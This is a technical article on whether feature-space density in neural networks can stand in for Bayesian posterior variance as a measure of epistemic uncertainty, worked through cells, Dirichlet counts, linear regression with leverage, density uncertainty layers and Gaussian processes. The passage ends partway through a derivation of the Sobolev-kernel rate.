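# Feature-space density as an evidence count and as a stand-in for Bayesian posterior variance

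## What a feature density and a posterior variance each measure

A neural network returns a prediction for any input of the right format, even when its training data held nothing similar. Users therefore often want a measure of how much relevant data the network had. Feature density and posterior variance are two such measures. Feature density is roughly how common similar inputs were in training, with similarity judged by the network's internal representation. Posterior variance, a Bayesian measure, is the spread that remains in the plausible values of the predicted quantity after the model has taken the data into account. For a large network, density is easy to compute but exact posterior variance is usually infeasible, so practitioners often treat the density as if it were the variance. Whether that is justified depends on how they intend to use the number.

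### The feature map and its density

In most networks, all the layers but the last turn the input x into a feature vector z, often with hundreds of entries, and the last layer combines those entries into a prediction. The function that takes x to z is the feature map. A feature density is a probability density p(z) fitted to the feature vectors of the training inputs.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use about the simplest version of feature-space density. They train an image classifier, run the training images through it once more, and fit a Gaussian to each class using the mean and covariance of its feature vectors. Each Gaussian's density at a point depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the class mean in standard deviations along each direction of the covariance. For a new image, they add up the Gaussian densities at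 its feature vector, weighting each by its class's share of the data. This requires no examples of unfamiliar images.

The case for reading low density as lack of knowledge rests on a working definition. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge at x should be high when the model has never seen x, and should fall once the model has trained on x. Density moves the opposite way, since it is low in an empty region and rises when a point is added there. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) directly equates high density under the training distribution with low uncertainty. But the argument establishes only that uncertainty should fall as density rises, not by how much. The reciprocal of the density, its negative logarithm and the posterior variance can all fall when data are added at x, but their values have little in common.

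### Lack of knowledge and noise

The uncertainty in question is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more data would reduce it. More data would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

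Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can refuse to answer, wait or collect more data. It may not matter if the system must answer at once. They also show that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on how the model describes its inputs. Two classes that overlap on one feature can separate cleanly once a second feature is available. A feature map that discards the second feature would therefore make reducible uncertainty look like noise.

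The help-seeking system in *GEM* (2025) is a good example of this distinction. Wu, Cheng and colleagues built it for software agents that operate phones, computers and browsers through the screen, where an agent that guesses at an instruction beyond its abilities might accidentally reset a phone. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on Android tasks, took an internal vector for each training pair of screenshot and instruction, and measured each vector's distance from the average vector. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these distances rather than to the vectors. If a new input's distance is more than a set number of standard deviations from every component of the mixture, the agent stops and notifies the user. In a variant, the agent hands the step to GPT-4o, a stronger model in the cloud. The handoff raised the share of correct steps from 49.38% to 58.78% on a test set that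 mixed tasks from the training collection with tasks from another.

The baseline is an agent that never asks for help, so part of the gain comes from the cloud model's skill. The score is also crude, since two inputs on opposite sides of the average vector can receive the same value. Within the Android collection, the agent succeeded more often on inputs far from the average than on those near it, so distance from the average alone would have been a poor measure of ignorance.

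Other systems of this type differ mainly in how they define "unfamiliar". The agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) plays a video game and asks for help when its internal representation of the current frame lies too far from the centre of a tight sphere around the training frames. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) treats the problem theoretically. Its agent acts alone when its situation is close to earlier relevant queries and otherwise consults a mentor, aiming to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Each system computes one score and uses it only to check whether it crosses a threshold.

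### Posterior variance and the equivalent count

Bayesian regression starts from a prior distribution over the unknown function value f(x), with variance s². Each observation is the function value plus noise of variance σ². The variance of f(x) after conditioning on the data is the posterior variance v(x). The next observation at x also includes noise, so its variance, the posterior predictive variance, is v(x) + σ². Here v(x) is the epistemic part and σ² is the aleatoric part. A system that asked for help whenever the sum was large would keep asking about inputs with noisy observations, however much data it had.

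There is a simple case in which density and posterior variance carry the same information. Suppose that inputs fall into separate cells, that each cell has its own unknown mean, and that knowing one mean is no help with any other. A cell that has received m observations then has posterior variance

v = 1 / (1/s² + m/σ²).

The reciprocal of the posterior variance v is the sum of 1/s² from the prior and 1/σ² from each of the m observations. Equivalently, v = σ²/(m + σ²/s²), so the prior has the same effect on v as σ²/s² earlier observations.

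Solving for m gives a quantity that is useful well beyond this example. The equivalent count at x is the number of noisy observations at x alone that would produce the same posterior variance:

equivalent count = σ² × (1/v(x) − 1/s²).

In separate cells it equals m exactly. The natural density estimate for a cell is its frequency, m/N, where N is the size of the whole dataset, so multiplying that estimate by N also gives m. The table uses a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and N = 1,000.

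| Observations in the cell, m | Frequency | Posterior variance | Posterior predictive variance | Equivalent count | Frequency × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.286 | 4.286 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.038 | 4.038 | 100 | 100 |

The prior here is worth four observations, so the first observation removes only a fifth of the prior variance. As m grows, the posterior variance approaches σ²/m. The predictive variance hardly changes, so it alone gives little information about how much data the cell has received.

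Versions of this relation are standard in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and must decide which actions it has tried too rarely. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) uses σ²/n as an upper bound on the posterior variance of a mean reward after n visits. In *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024), posterior variance also falls in inverse proportion to visits. For a model that is linear in its features, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) defines an "effective number of samples" in the direction of a feature vector, which is close to the equivalent count. When the features divide inputs into separate cells, this number is the visit count plus a constant from the regularization, which acts as a prior. The equivalent count subtracts the prior's contribution,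 so it is zero when there is no data.

The conversion can also be done by simulation. The average of m independent draws with mean zero and variance one has variance 1/m, so m can be recovered from the spread among many models, each trained to predict such an average. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) concludes from a result of this type that a Bayesian posterior can generally be converted into pseudo-counts. A pseudo-count is a number of observations that a model assigns to an input without counting them. The term usually refers to numbers derived from a density model, as in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which calculates them from the change in a feature density when the agent observes the same features again.

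The agreement depends on the cells having equal noise. Ten observations with noise variance 0.4 leave the same posterior variance, 0.038, as a hundred with noise variance 4. Density can't reflect this match because it depends only on where the inputs fell. The equivalent count is still 10 and 100 if the formula uses each cell's own noise variance, so in that sense density is closer to the equivalent count than to the posterior variance.

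### Counts of classes

In classification the unknown is a list of class probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such lists, with one positive parameter per class, and one can read its parameters as a record of class counts. It is conjugate to class observations, meaning that the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution: an observation of a class simply adds one to that class's parameter. The mean probability p of a class is its parameter divided by the total, and the variance of that probability is

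p(1 − p) / (total count + 1).

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) starts every class at 1, which makes all sets of class probabilities equally plausible before any data. A model's evidence is the amount it adds to these starting values. Posterior Network computes this evidence from a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives an exact, normalized density over features.

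With two classes, this flat prior and no data, the total is 2, the mean probability is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25/3, or 0.083. The variance falls to 0.05 after one observation of each class and to 0.0012 after a hundred of each, while the mean stays at 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty has then almost gone, but aleatoric uncertainty is as large as ever, as it is for a coin that has landed heads in 100 of 200 tosses.

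The formula has the same form as the one for cells, with p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, in place of σ². If the observations leave the mean unchanged, the equivalent count computed with that noise variance again equals the number of observations. But if all two hundred observations had belonged to one class, the variance would be about 0.000024, roughly fifty times smaller than for the even split. Unlike in regression with known noise, where the posterior variance depends only on where the inputs lie, in classification it also depends on the outcomes. A feature density that ignores labels has the same value for the even split and the single-class case.

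### When no two inputs coincide

Images, sentences and sensor readings do not fall into cells, and almost every new input differs from all those the model was trained on. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* makes the stronger point that in a large state space a learner may never visit even the same neighbourhood twice. If each distinct input were treated as its own cell, the formula for cells would return the prior variance for every new input. The formula therefore needs a rule for how much an observation counts as evidence about nearby inputs.

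In a Bayesian model, a kernel lets an observation at one input count as partial evidence at another. A kernel is a function that gives the prior covariance between the function values at any two inputs, and a Gaussian process uses that covariance to condition on data. With the numbers in the table, if the value at a neighbour has prior correlation 0.5 with the value at x, one observation at the neighbour lowers the variance at x from 1 to 0.95. This is equivalent to a count of 0.21 observations at x. A deep kernel applies a kernel to the outputs of a neural feature map, so two inputs are neighbours when the network gives them similar features.

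A density estimator spreads each observation's influence across feature space. The method of Mukhoti and colleagues fits one Gaussian to each class, so a training image at one edge of the class can raise the density at the opposite edge. The kernel behind a posterior variance also spreads influence, but it reflects how smoothly the predicted quantity varies, while a density estimator reflects how the inputs are scattered. If the quantity varies slowly, a few widely spaced observations can determine it precisely in regions where the density is close to zero.

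With a neural network, the feature map largely determines which inputs count as similar before either the density or the posterior variance is computed. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a network trained on an Atari game will tend to give similar features to screens that differ only in background and distinct features to screens that differ only in the position of the ball. They also acknowledge that their variance formula leaves out uncertainty in the feature map itself.

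Since the two measures no longer coincide automatically, the useful question is how much agreement a given application needs. There are three grades.

Density and posterior variance agree in order when inputs with lower density always have higher variance. This is enough for a system that refers the least familiar five per cent of its inputs to a person. Any decreasing function of the density, such as the reciprocal or the negative logarithm, selects the same inputs.

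Agreement in rate means that the uncertainty derived from the density falls as fast as the posterior variance as data accumulate. A normalized density alone doesn't achieve this, because it integrates to one whatever the size of the dataset. Doubling the data from the same source leaves the density roughly unchanged but halves the variance in a well-filled cell. Multiplying the density by the dataset size N fixes this in the cell example. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the density rose when they trained on larger subsets of a digit dataset, but each subset produced a new network with its own feature space, and densities from different feature spaces have no common unit. Rate matters when a threshold stays fixed while the dataset grows, or when an agent has to reduce its exploration of an action at the right speed.

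The two measures agree in scale when they give the same number. O'Donoghue and colleagues did not need this agreement, because they multiplied their uncertainty by a constant tuned on the games, which corrects any error of scale. A density has no natural scale because it is an amount per unit of volume in feature space. Doubling every entry of a 64-entry feature vector and halving the last layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the density by 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Scale matters when an application adds the number to something else, such as a noise variance or the starting value of 1 in a Dirichlet prior. Adding evidence of 0.01 to that prior barely changes it, while adding 100 makes the prior's contribution negligible.

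## Bayesian linear regression on fixed features: variance as negative log density

When inputs do not fall into separate cells, the simplest model with an exact posterior variance is linear regression on the feature vector z. The model predicts a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = wᵀz, so an observation at one input gives information about the weights w and therefore about f at other inputs. We assume the feature map is fixed before the data arrive, so only the weights are unknown.

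### The posterior variance as an energy

Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and let each of N observations carry noise of variance σ². Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the training feature vectors. The inverse of the weights' covariance matrix starts at I/τ², where I is the identity matrix, and each observation adds zzᵀ/σ² to it. After N observations the weights therefore have covariance (ZᵀZ/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹, and the variance of the weighted sum at a given z is

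v(x) = zᵀ(ZᵀZ/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹z.

The observed outcomes do not appear in this formula.

Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, rearrange the formula so that a density becomes visible. Define

Σ = (ZᵀZ + (σ²/τ²)I)/N.

The first part, ZᵀZ/N, is the covariance of the training features measured around the origin. The second comes from the prior and shrinks as N grows. Taking σ²/N outside the inverse gives

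v(x) = (σ²/N) zᵀΣ⁻¹z = (2σ²/N) E(z), with E(z) = ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

E(z) is the energy of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The density of that Gaussian is exp(−E(z)) times a constant, so the energy is the negative log density up to an additive constant. Since the energy is zero at the origin, the relation can also be written as

v(x) = (2σ²/N) log(p(0)/p(z)).

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the features are far from Gaussian. The ratio also doesn't depend on the units of the features, since rescaling them changes p(0) and p(z) by the same factor, as long as the prior on the weights changes to match.

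The formula has an odd centre, however. At z = 0 the prediction is zero whatever the weights are, so the posterior variance there is zero even if no training input came near. The usual remedy is an intercept, which amounts to appending a constant 1 to every feature vector. Write the function as a + bᵀ(z − m), where m is the mean of the training features, and make the prior flat by letting τ² grow without limit. The errors in a and b are then uncorrelated. The level a has variance σ²/N, and so does the slope along any direction when one standard deviation of the features is the unit of length. At Mahalanobis distance d from the mean, the slope's error is multiplied by d, so

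v(x) = (σ²/N)(1 + d²).

A Gaussian fitted to the features, with its own mean, has negative log density ½d² plus a constant. Negative log density therefore ranks inputs in exactly the same order as posterior variance. As with any normalized density, agreement in rate still requires a correction for N.

### Leverage

Statisticians have long used the same quantity, up to a factor of σ², under the name leverage score. In least-squares regression, each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the observed outcomes, and the leverage score of a training point is the weight of its own outcome in its fitted value. If a point's leverage is 0.3, raising its outcome by 1 raises its fitted value by 0.3. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that leverage lies between 0 and 1 and that the variance of the fitted value is σ² times the leverage. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength μ on the squared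 coefficients, and its leverage score is zᵀ(ZᵀZ + μI)⁻¹z, which equals v(x)/σ² when μ = σ²/τ². *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* (2024) describes the ridge score as a measure of self-influence and notes its use in detecting outliers.

*Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022) proves that a training point's squared Mahalanobis distance is N − 1 times its leverage in the centred data. That squared distance is the d² in the formula above, apart from whether the covariance is divided by N or N − 1.

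Because leverage cannot exceed 1, the posterior variance at a training point cannot exceed the noise variance, however isolated the point is. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the relationship between Bayesian error bars and the input data density*, warn about this bound in models with one noise variance for all inputs. If most of the data lie in one dense region, that region largely determines the estimate of σ². A single point elsewhere then reduces the posterior variance there below this estimate, although one observation gives almost no information about the noise nearby.

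For an input outside the training set, v(x)/σ² can be arbitrarily large. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) instead uses the leverage a new point would have if added to the sample. This equals v(x)/(v(x) + σ²), the epistemic share of the posterior predictive variance. A value near 1 means that one observation at x would almost completely determine the prediction there. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) extends leverage to other Bayesian models and to new inputs by comparing independent draws from the posterior. For a classifier, its score is high when plausible parameter values lead to very different predictions.

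### How many observations is a distance worth?

Under a flat prior, the term 1/s² in the equivalent count is zero, so the count is σ²/v(x), or N/(1 + d²). In an example with N = 1,000 and two features with identity covariance, the count at distance d is 1,000/(1 + d²), and the fitted Gaussian has density exp(−d²/2)/(2π).

| Mahalanobis distance | Negative log density | Posterior variance, in units of σ² | Equivalent count | N × density |
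|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 159 |
| 1 | 2.34 | 0.002 | 500 | 96.5 |
| 3 | 6.34 | 0.010 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 19.84 | 0.037 | 27 | 0.0000024 |

The posterior variance rises by 0.001σ² for every increase of 0.5 in the negative log density. The equivalent count and the density, in the last two columns, agree only in how they order the rows. Their gap in the first row comes only from the units of the features, but no choice of units would make the rows below match as well. Between the mean and distance 6, the equivalent count falls by a factor of 37 and the density by a factor of about 66 million.

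Suppose an agent asks for help wherever it has fewer than ten observations' worth of data. It starts asking at a distance of about 10 if it uses the posterior variance, and at about 2.4 if it uses N × density in these units.

The count at distance 6 is as high as 27 observations, even though a training input that far out is very unlikely, because Bayesian linear regression assumes that the function is a straight line in the features. Every observation helps to fix the line's slope, so predictions lose precision only gradually as they move away from the data. If the line does continue that far, the count is right, and a density-based count is far too low.

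The difference in scale grows with the number of features. The average squared Mahalanobis distance over the training data equals the number of features, so with 64 features a typical training input has d² near 64. Its posterior variance is 65 times the value at the mean, but the Gaussian density there is only about 10⁻¹⁴ of its peak. If one read N × density as a count, this typical input would appear to have no data supporting it. Later methods for turning densities into pseudo-counts have to deal with this problem.

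### Two clusters

Posterior variance and negative log density rank inputs in the same order when the density is a single Gaussian fitted to the data, but the order can differ for a mixture. Suppose 500 training inputs lie around −5 on one feature and 500 around +5, each group with standard deviation 1. The combined data have mean 0 and variance 26. Linear regression with an intercept gives an equivalent count of 510 at the centre of either cluster and 1,000 midway between them, where there are no data. A mixture of two Gaussians, one per cluster, reverses this ranking, with N × density equal to 199 at a cluster's centre and 0.0015 midway.

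The linear result holds because the value of a straight line at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two cluster centres. Each cluster determines the value at its own centre with variance of about σ²/500, and the average of two independent estimates with that variance has variance σ²/1000. The variance is lower at the midpoint because the estimate there uses all the data equally, instead of relying mostly on one cluster as the estimate at each centre does.

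The linear posterior is right if the function is linear in the features. If the function can bend between the clusters, its values at the clusters only weakly constrain its values between them, and the mixture density gives the better ranking. The data don't determine which case holds, because both kinds of function can fit the two clusters equally well. The same choice arises in a classifier whose feature map has separated the classes into clusters. The class-by-class density of Mukhoti and colleagues is low between two classes, whereas the posterior variance of a linear output can be lowest there.

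Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the predictive variance of exact Bayesian linear regression is convex, so on any straight segment it can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. They then fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 units to two clusters of inputs. As references for the exact posterior, they used a slow sampling method and the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide network approaches. Both references were markedly less certain between the clusters than near them, as one would expect from models whose functions can bend.

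A linear output layer can behave this way too if its features are nonlinear in the input. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a hidden layer normally and then applied exact Bayesian linear regression to its outputs. The variance rose between the clusters. It was still convex in z, but the path between the clusters is curved in feature space, so the input midway between them need not have features midway between theirs. The rise disappeared when they approximated the posterior by treating the output weights as independent. This approximation corresponds to a Gaussian energy with a diagonal covariance matrix, which misses unusual combinations of individually ordinary features.

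They also tested how real functions behave in such gaps by taking standard regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), sorting the data by one input variable at a time, and keeping the middle third for testing. On the power, protein and wine datasets, a network with a single set of weights and no weight uncertainty was competitive with the Bayesian methods, so its confidence in the gap was harmless. On the energy and naval datasets, the same confidence was a serious error, and the network's log-likelihoods were dozens or hundreds of units worse than those of a method that applies the linear formula to the network's gradients.

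With enough local features, linear regression can even track a two-peaked input density. Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians and fitted models with 16 basis functions and an intercept. The reciprocal of the posterior variance closely followed the density, including the dip between the peaks. Their explanation is that, where data are plentiful, each prediction depends mainly on nearby observations. The variance is then about

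σ² / (N × p(x) × V(x)),

where p(x) is here the density of the inputs themselves and V(x) is the size of the neighbourhood that the prediction draws on. The approximation breaks down in sparse regions, where predictions draw on outcomes from far away.

This reciprocal law is compatible with the negative log density because the two refer to different spaces. To see this for the separate cells of the previous section, let feature i be 1 for inputs in cell i and 0 otherwise, so that the formula for v(x) reduces to the earlier one for cells. With a flat prior, the Gaussian energy in feature space for a cell with m observations is N/(2m), half the reciprocal of the cell's frequency. The posterior variance is therefore both a negative log density in feature space and a reciprocal density in input space.

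### Classification gives training points unequal weight

In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, the posterior has no exact formula, so Park and Blei approximate it with a Gaussian centered at the best-fitting weights. Each training point adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the inverse covariance, where p is its predicted class probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

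The posterior variance of the weighted sum wᵀz, before it is converted to a probability, is therefore the energy of a Gaussian fitted to weighted features. Training points near the decision boundary get the most weight. A Gaussian that weights all training points equally can rank new inputs differently, even when the features form no clusters and the Gaussian is fitted without error. This difference matters for accurate classifiers, which assign most training inputs probabilities close to 0 or 1, so those inputs get little weight.

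### Directions that the training features never span

When there are fewer observations than features, or when a hidden unit outputs zero on every training input, the training features have no component along some directions of feature space. The observations then give no information about the weight along such a direction, so its variance stays at the prior value τ².

With a prior weight variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, a unit that is zero on every training input contributes 1 × 2² = 4 to the posterior variance when a new input sets it to 2, regardless of the training set's size. If the unit had instead varied independently around zero with variance 1 across 1,000 training inputs, it would have contributed about 0.016. Williams and colleagues state the general rule that if the function value at an input has zero prior covariance with the values at all the training points, its posterior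 variance equals its prior variance.

An empty direction makes a density estimator's covariance matrix singular, so the Gaussian has no proper density. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the diagonal. Comparing the result with the formula for Σ shows that this implies a prior weight variance of σ²/(Nε). With N = 1,000, σ² = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the implied variance is 4,000. If the dataset grows tenfold and ε stays the same, the variance falls to 400, even though the data still contain no information about that weight. Setting ε for numerical convenience therefore also determines how unfamiliar an input in an empty direction will seem.

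Observations in one region also affect the two measures differently in other regions. Williams and colleagues prove that, in this model, adding an observation never raises the posterior variance anywhere. But a normalized density must integrate to one, so adding observations in one region generally lowers it in others. This can make an input look less familiar even though the model has only gained information.

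### Density uncertainty layers

In deep networks, common approximations to the posterior often lose the connection between variance and density. Park and Blei propose to restore it by construction. Under their density uncertainty criterion, the variance of a model's output must be proportional to the energy of a density model fitted to the training inputs. Their density uncertainty layer imposes this on each linear layer of a network, using a Gaussian energy over the layer's inputs h. The output of unit j is

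wⱼ·h + εⱼ√E(h) + ηⱼ,

where wⱼ is an ordinary fixed weight vector and εⱼ and ηⱼ are independent Gaussian noise terms with variances γⱼ and βⱼ. The output's variance is therefore γⱼE(h) + βⱼ, so it rises in a straight line with the energy.

Training fits each layer's Gaussian to the inputs that reach the layer, while a second objective fits the weights and noise variances to the prediction task. At test time the network makes several passes with fresh noise, and the spread of its outputs measures its uncertainty. In Bayesian linear regression the factor multiplying the energy is 2σ²/N. The corresponding factor here, γⱼ, is a trained parameter, so the layer's definition doesn't force the variance to fall at the Bayesian rate of 1/N as the dataset grows.

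Proportionality within each layer does not carry over to the whole network. Park and Blei's proposition concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. It assumes that each layer's variance lies between two fixed multiples of its energy, that the weights are bounded, and that the activation function never increases distances. It concludes that the variance of each network output is at least C times the expected sum of the layers' energies, for some constant C. This guarantee is weak because it includes no upper bound, so familiar inputs could also have high variance, and it does not establish that variance and energy rank inputs in the same order. The proposition also does not state that C is positive. If it were not, the bound would be trivial, since variance is never negative.

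The experiments are more encouraging. On a toy problem with inputs from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, a small network of these layers was less certain in the gap between the two ranges, while several common approximations were not. A Gaussian centred on zero has its lowest energy in the middle of that gap, so the added uncertainty probably came from the Gaussian fitted to the hidden units. This would match what Foong, Li and colleagues found for linear regression on a trained hidden layer.

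The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The baseline columns give the best result any competing method achieved on that measure.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, density layers | Accuracy, best baseline | Calibration error, density layers | Calibration error, best baseline |
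|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 68.0% | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 96.2% | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 82.3% | 81.1% | 0.029 | 0.032 |

The density layers greatly reduced calibration error in the small network but hardly changed it in the large one. The baselines were dropout and variational methods, plus two Gaussian-process output layers for the large network. Park and Blei did not compare their layers with deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks and are a standard baseline for uncertainty estimates.

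They also tested whether the networks could tell CIFAR images from photographs of house numbers, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen house number would be scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen CIFAR image. For the density network trained on CIFAR-100, this probability was 0.80, against 0.68 for the best baseline. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.893 against 0.880, with a standard deviation of 0.056 over three runs. The density network's score was the distance of the energy in its last convolutional layer from the average, in either direction, rather than its predictive variance. The baselines used their highest class probability. The result therefore supports energy as a detector of unfamiliar images but does not test the layer's variance. Treating unusually low energy as a sign of unfamiliarity also departs from the density criterion, under which it should mean high familiarity.

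On nine UCI regression datasets, density layers had the best likelihood and the smallest error on six. The clearest gain was on the naval dataset. On the Boston housing, concrete and energy datasets, the lead in likelihood was much smaller than the variation between random splits. Random splits also leave few gaps between training and test inputs, so they barely test the behaviour that motivated the method.

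Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, later turned the criterion into a score for networks that predict molecular properties, without using the layer. The score is the mutual information between the negative log density of the features and the predicted standard deviation. A training penalty that favoured features with low-variance weights raised this score and left accuracy and calibration about the same. Mutual information measures how closely two quantities are related but not in which direction, so a network that predicted the most uncertainty for its most familiar molecules could also score well. Choi and colleagues checked the direction separately by comparing maps of density and uncertainty.

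## Gaussian processes: how variance falls with the number of nearby observations

If a function can bend, an observation is mainly evidence about the function nearby, so posterior variance should follow density more closely than it does for a straight line. The Gaussian process is the standard Bayesian model for such functions, and for some kernels a theorem gives the rate at which its variance falls as density rises.

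### The variance formula

Under a Gaussian process, the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by the kernel k(x, x′). Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and let c(x) be the list of kernel values between x and each training input. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the standard result:

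v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c(x).

The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. Bayesian linear regression is the special case in which the kernel is τ² times the inner product of two feature vectors.

The formula again does not include the observed outcomes. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, observing one shifts the expected value of the other by an amount that depends on the observed value, but the reduction in the other's variance depends only on the covariances. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this property. Its measure of how unusual a point is equals a posterior variance, and computing it requires the locations of earlier points but no function values.

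This holds only if the kernel and the noise variance are fixed in advance. Users typically choose both by maximizing the probability of the observed labels, as *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) describes. The labels then affect the variance through these settings.

The formula also shows why, as in linear regression, an added observation never raises the variance. Let cov(x, x′) be the posterior covariance between the function values at x and x′. A new observation at x′ changes the variance at x to

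v(x) − cov(x, x′)² / (v(x′) + σ²).

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so it cannot be negative.

### One or two observations

The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2ℓ²), is a common choice. Here r is the distance between two inputs, and the lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated. The table gives the posterior variance at x for a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, with the equivalent count in brackets.

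| Distance from x, in lengthscales | One observation | Two at the same neighbour | One on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 (1.00) | 0.111 (2.00) | 0.111 (2.00) |
| 0.5 | 0.377 (0.41) | 0.308 (0.56) | 0.161 (1.30) |
| 1 | 0.706 (0.10) | 0.673 (0.12) | 0.469 (0.28) |
| 2 | 0.985 (0.004) | 0.984 (0.004) | 0.971 (0.008) |

An observation half a lengthscale from x counts as 0.41 of an observation at x, and an observation two lengthscales away counts for almost nothing. A kernel density estimate, which adds up a bump centred on each training input, would decline with distance in much the same way.

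In the last two columns, the two observations are equally far from x, but they either share a neighbour or lie on opposite sides. A density estimate built from symmetric bumps gives x the same density in both cases. At half a lengthscale, though, the posterior variance is 0.308 when they share a neighbour and 0.161 when they lie on opposite sides. Two observations at one neighbour mostly repeat each other, while observations on both sides also show how the function changes across x.

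Repeated observations at one neighbouring point eventually stop reducing the variance at x. If that point is one lengthscale away, the variance at x cannot fall below 0.632, the same variance that 0.15 of an observation at x would give. The density estimate at x, however, would keep rising relative to places that received no new data.

### Posterior variance as a minimum over functions

With many observations the matrix formula gives little insight, but the same variance has a description in which density is easier to see. Every kernel comes with a norm ‖f‖, which is large for functions that vary more sharply than the prior makes plausible. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, study a quantity that, for a finite set of training inputs, is

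C(x) = the minimum of (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)² + λ‖f‖² over all functions f with f(x) = 1.

This is the regularized Christoffel function. It takes its name from a classical tool in the theory of polynomials, which uses polynomials of limited degree in place of functions with a limited norm. Its reciprocal is a form of leverage score. If λ = σ²/N, multiplying that score by λ gives the posterior variance exactly:

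v(x) = λ/C(x).

To find C(x), we look for a function that equals 1 at x and is as close to zero as possible at the training inputs, without bending too sharply. If x lies in an empty region, a gentle bump centred on x has a small norm and is close to zero at the training inputs, so C(x) is small and the variance is high. In a crowded region, a gentle bump would be far from zero at many training inputs. The best function is then a narrow spike, which has a large norm, so C(x) is large and the variance is low.

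The identity can also be written without λ:

1/v(x) = the minimum of Σ f(xᵢ)²/σ² + ‖f‖² over all functions f with f(x) = 1.

In this form, the variance at x is high when some plausible function is 1 at x and nearly zero at every training input. Noisy observations at those inputs would look almost the same under such a function as under one that is zero everywhere.

For the separate cells of the first section, the best function is 1 in the cell that contains x and 0 in the others. C(x) is then the cell's frequency, m/N, plus λ divided by the prior variance. In general, the definition of the equivalent count gives

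equivalent count = N × C(x) − σ²/k(x, x).

So N × density is the right count only if the density matches C(x), apart from the constant that removes the prior's contribution.

### The rate for Sobolev kernels

How closely C(x) follows the density depends on the kernel's smoothness. A Sobolev kernel of smoothness s has a norm that is finite for functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable. In d input dimensions, s must be greater than d/2. (Here s is no longer the prior standard deviation and d is no longer a Mahalanobis distance.) The widely used Matérn kernels are of this type. Pauwels and colleagues replace the average over training inputs by an average over the density p from which they come, and prove that as λ tends to 0,

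C(x) ≈ λ^(d/(2s)) × p(x)^(1 − d/(2s)) / q₀

wherever p is positive and continuous. The constant q₀ depends on the kernel but not on the data. Substituting this into v(x) = λ/C(x), with λ = σ²/N, gives

v(x) ≈ q₀ × (σ²/(N p(x)))^(1 − d/(2s)).

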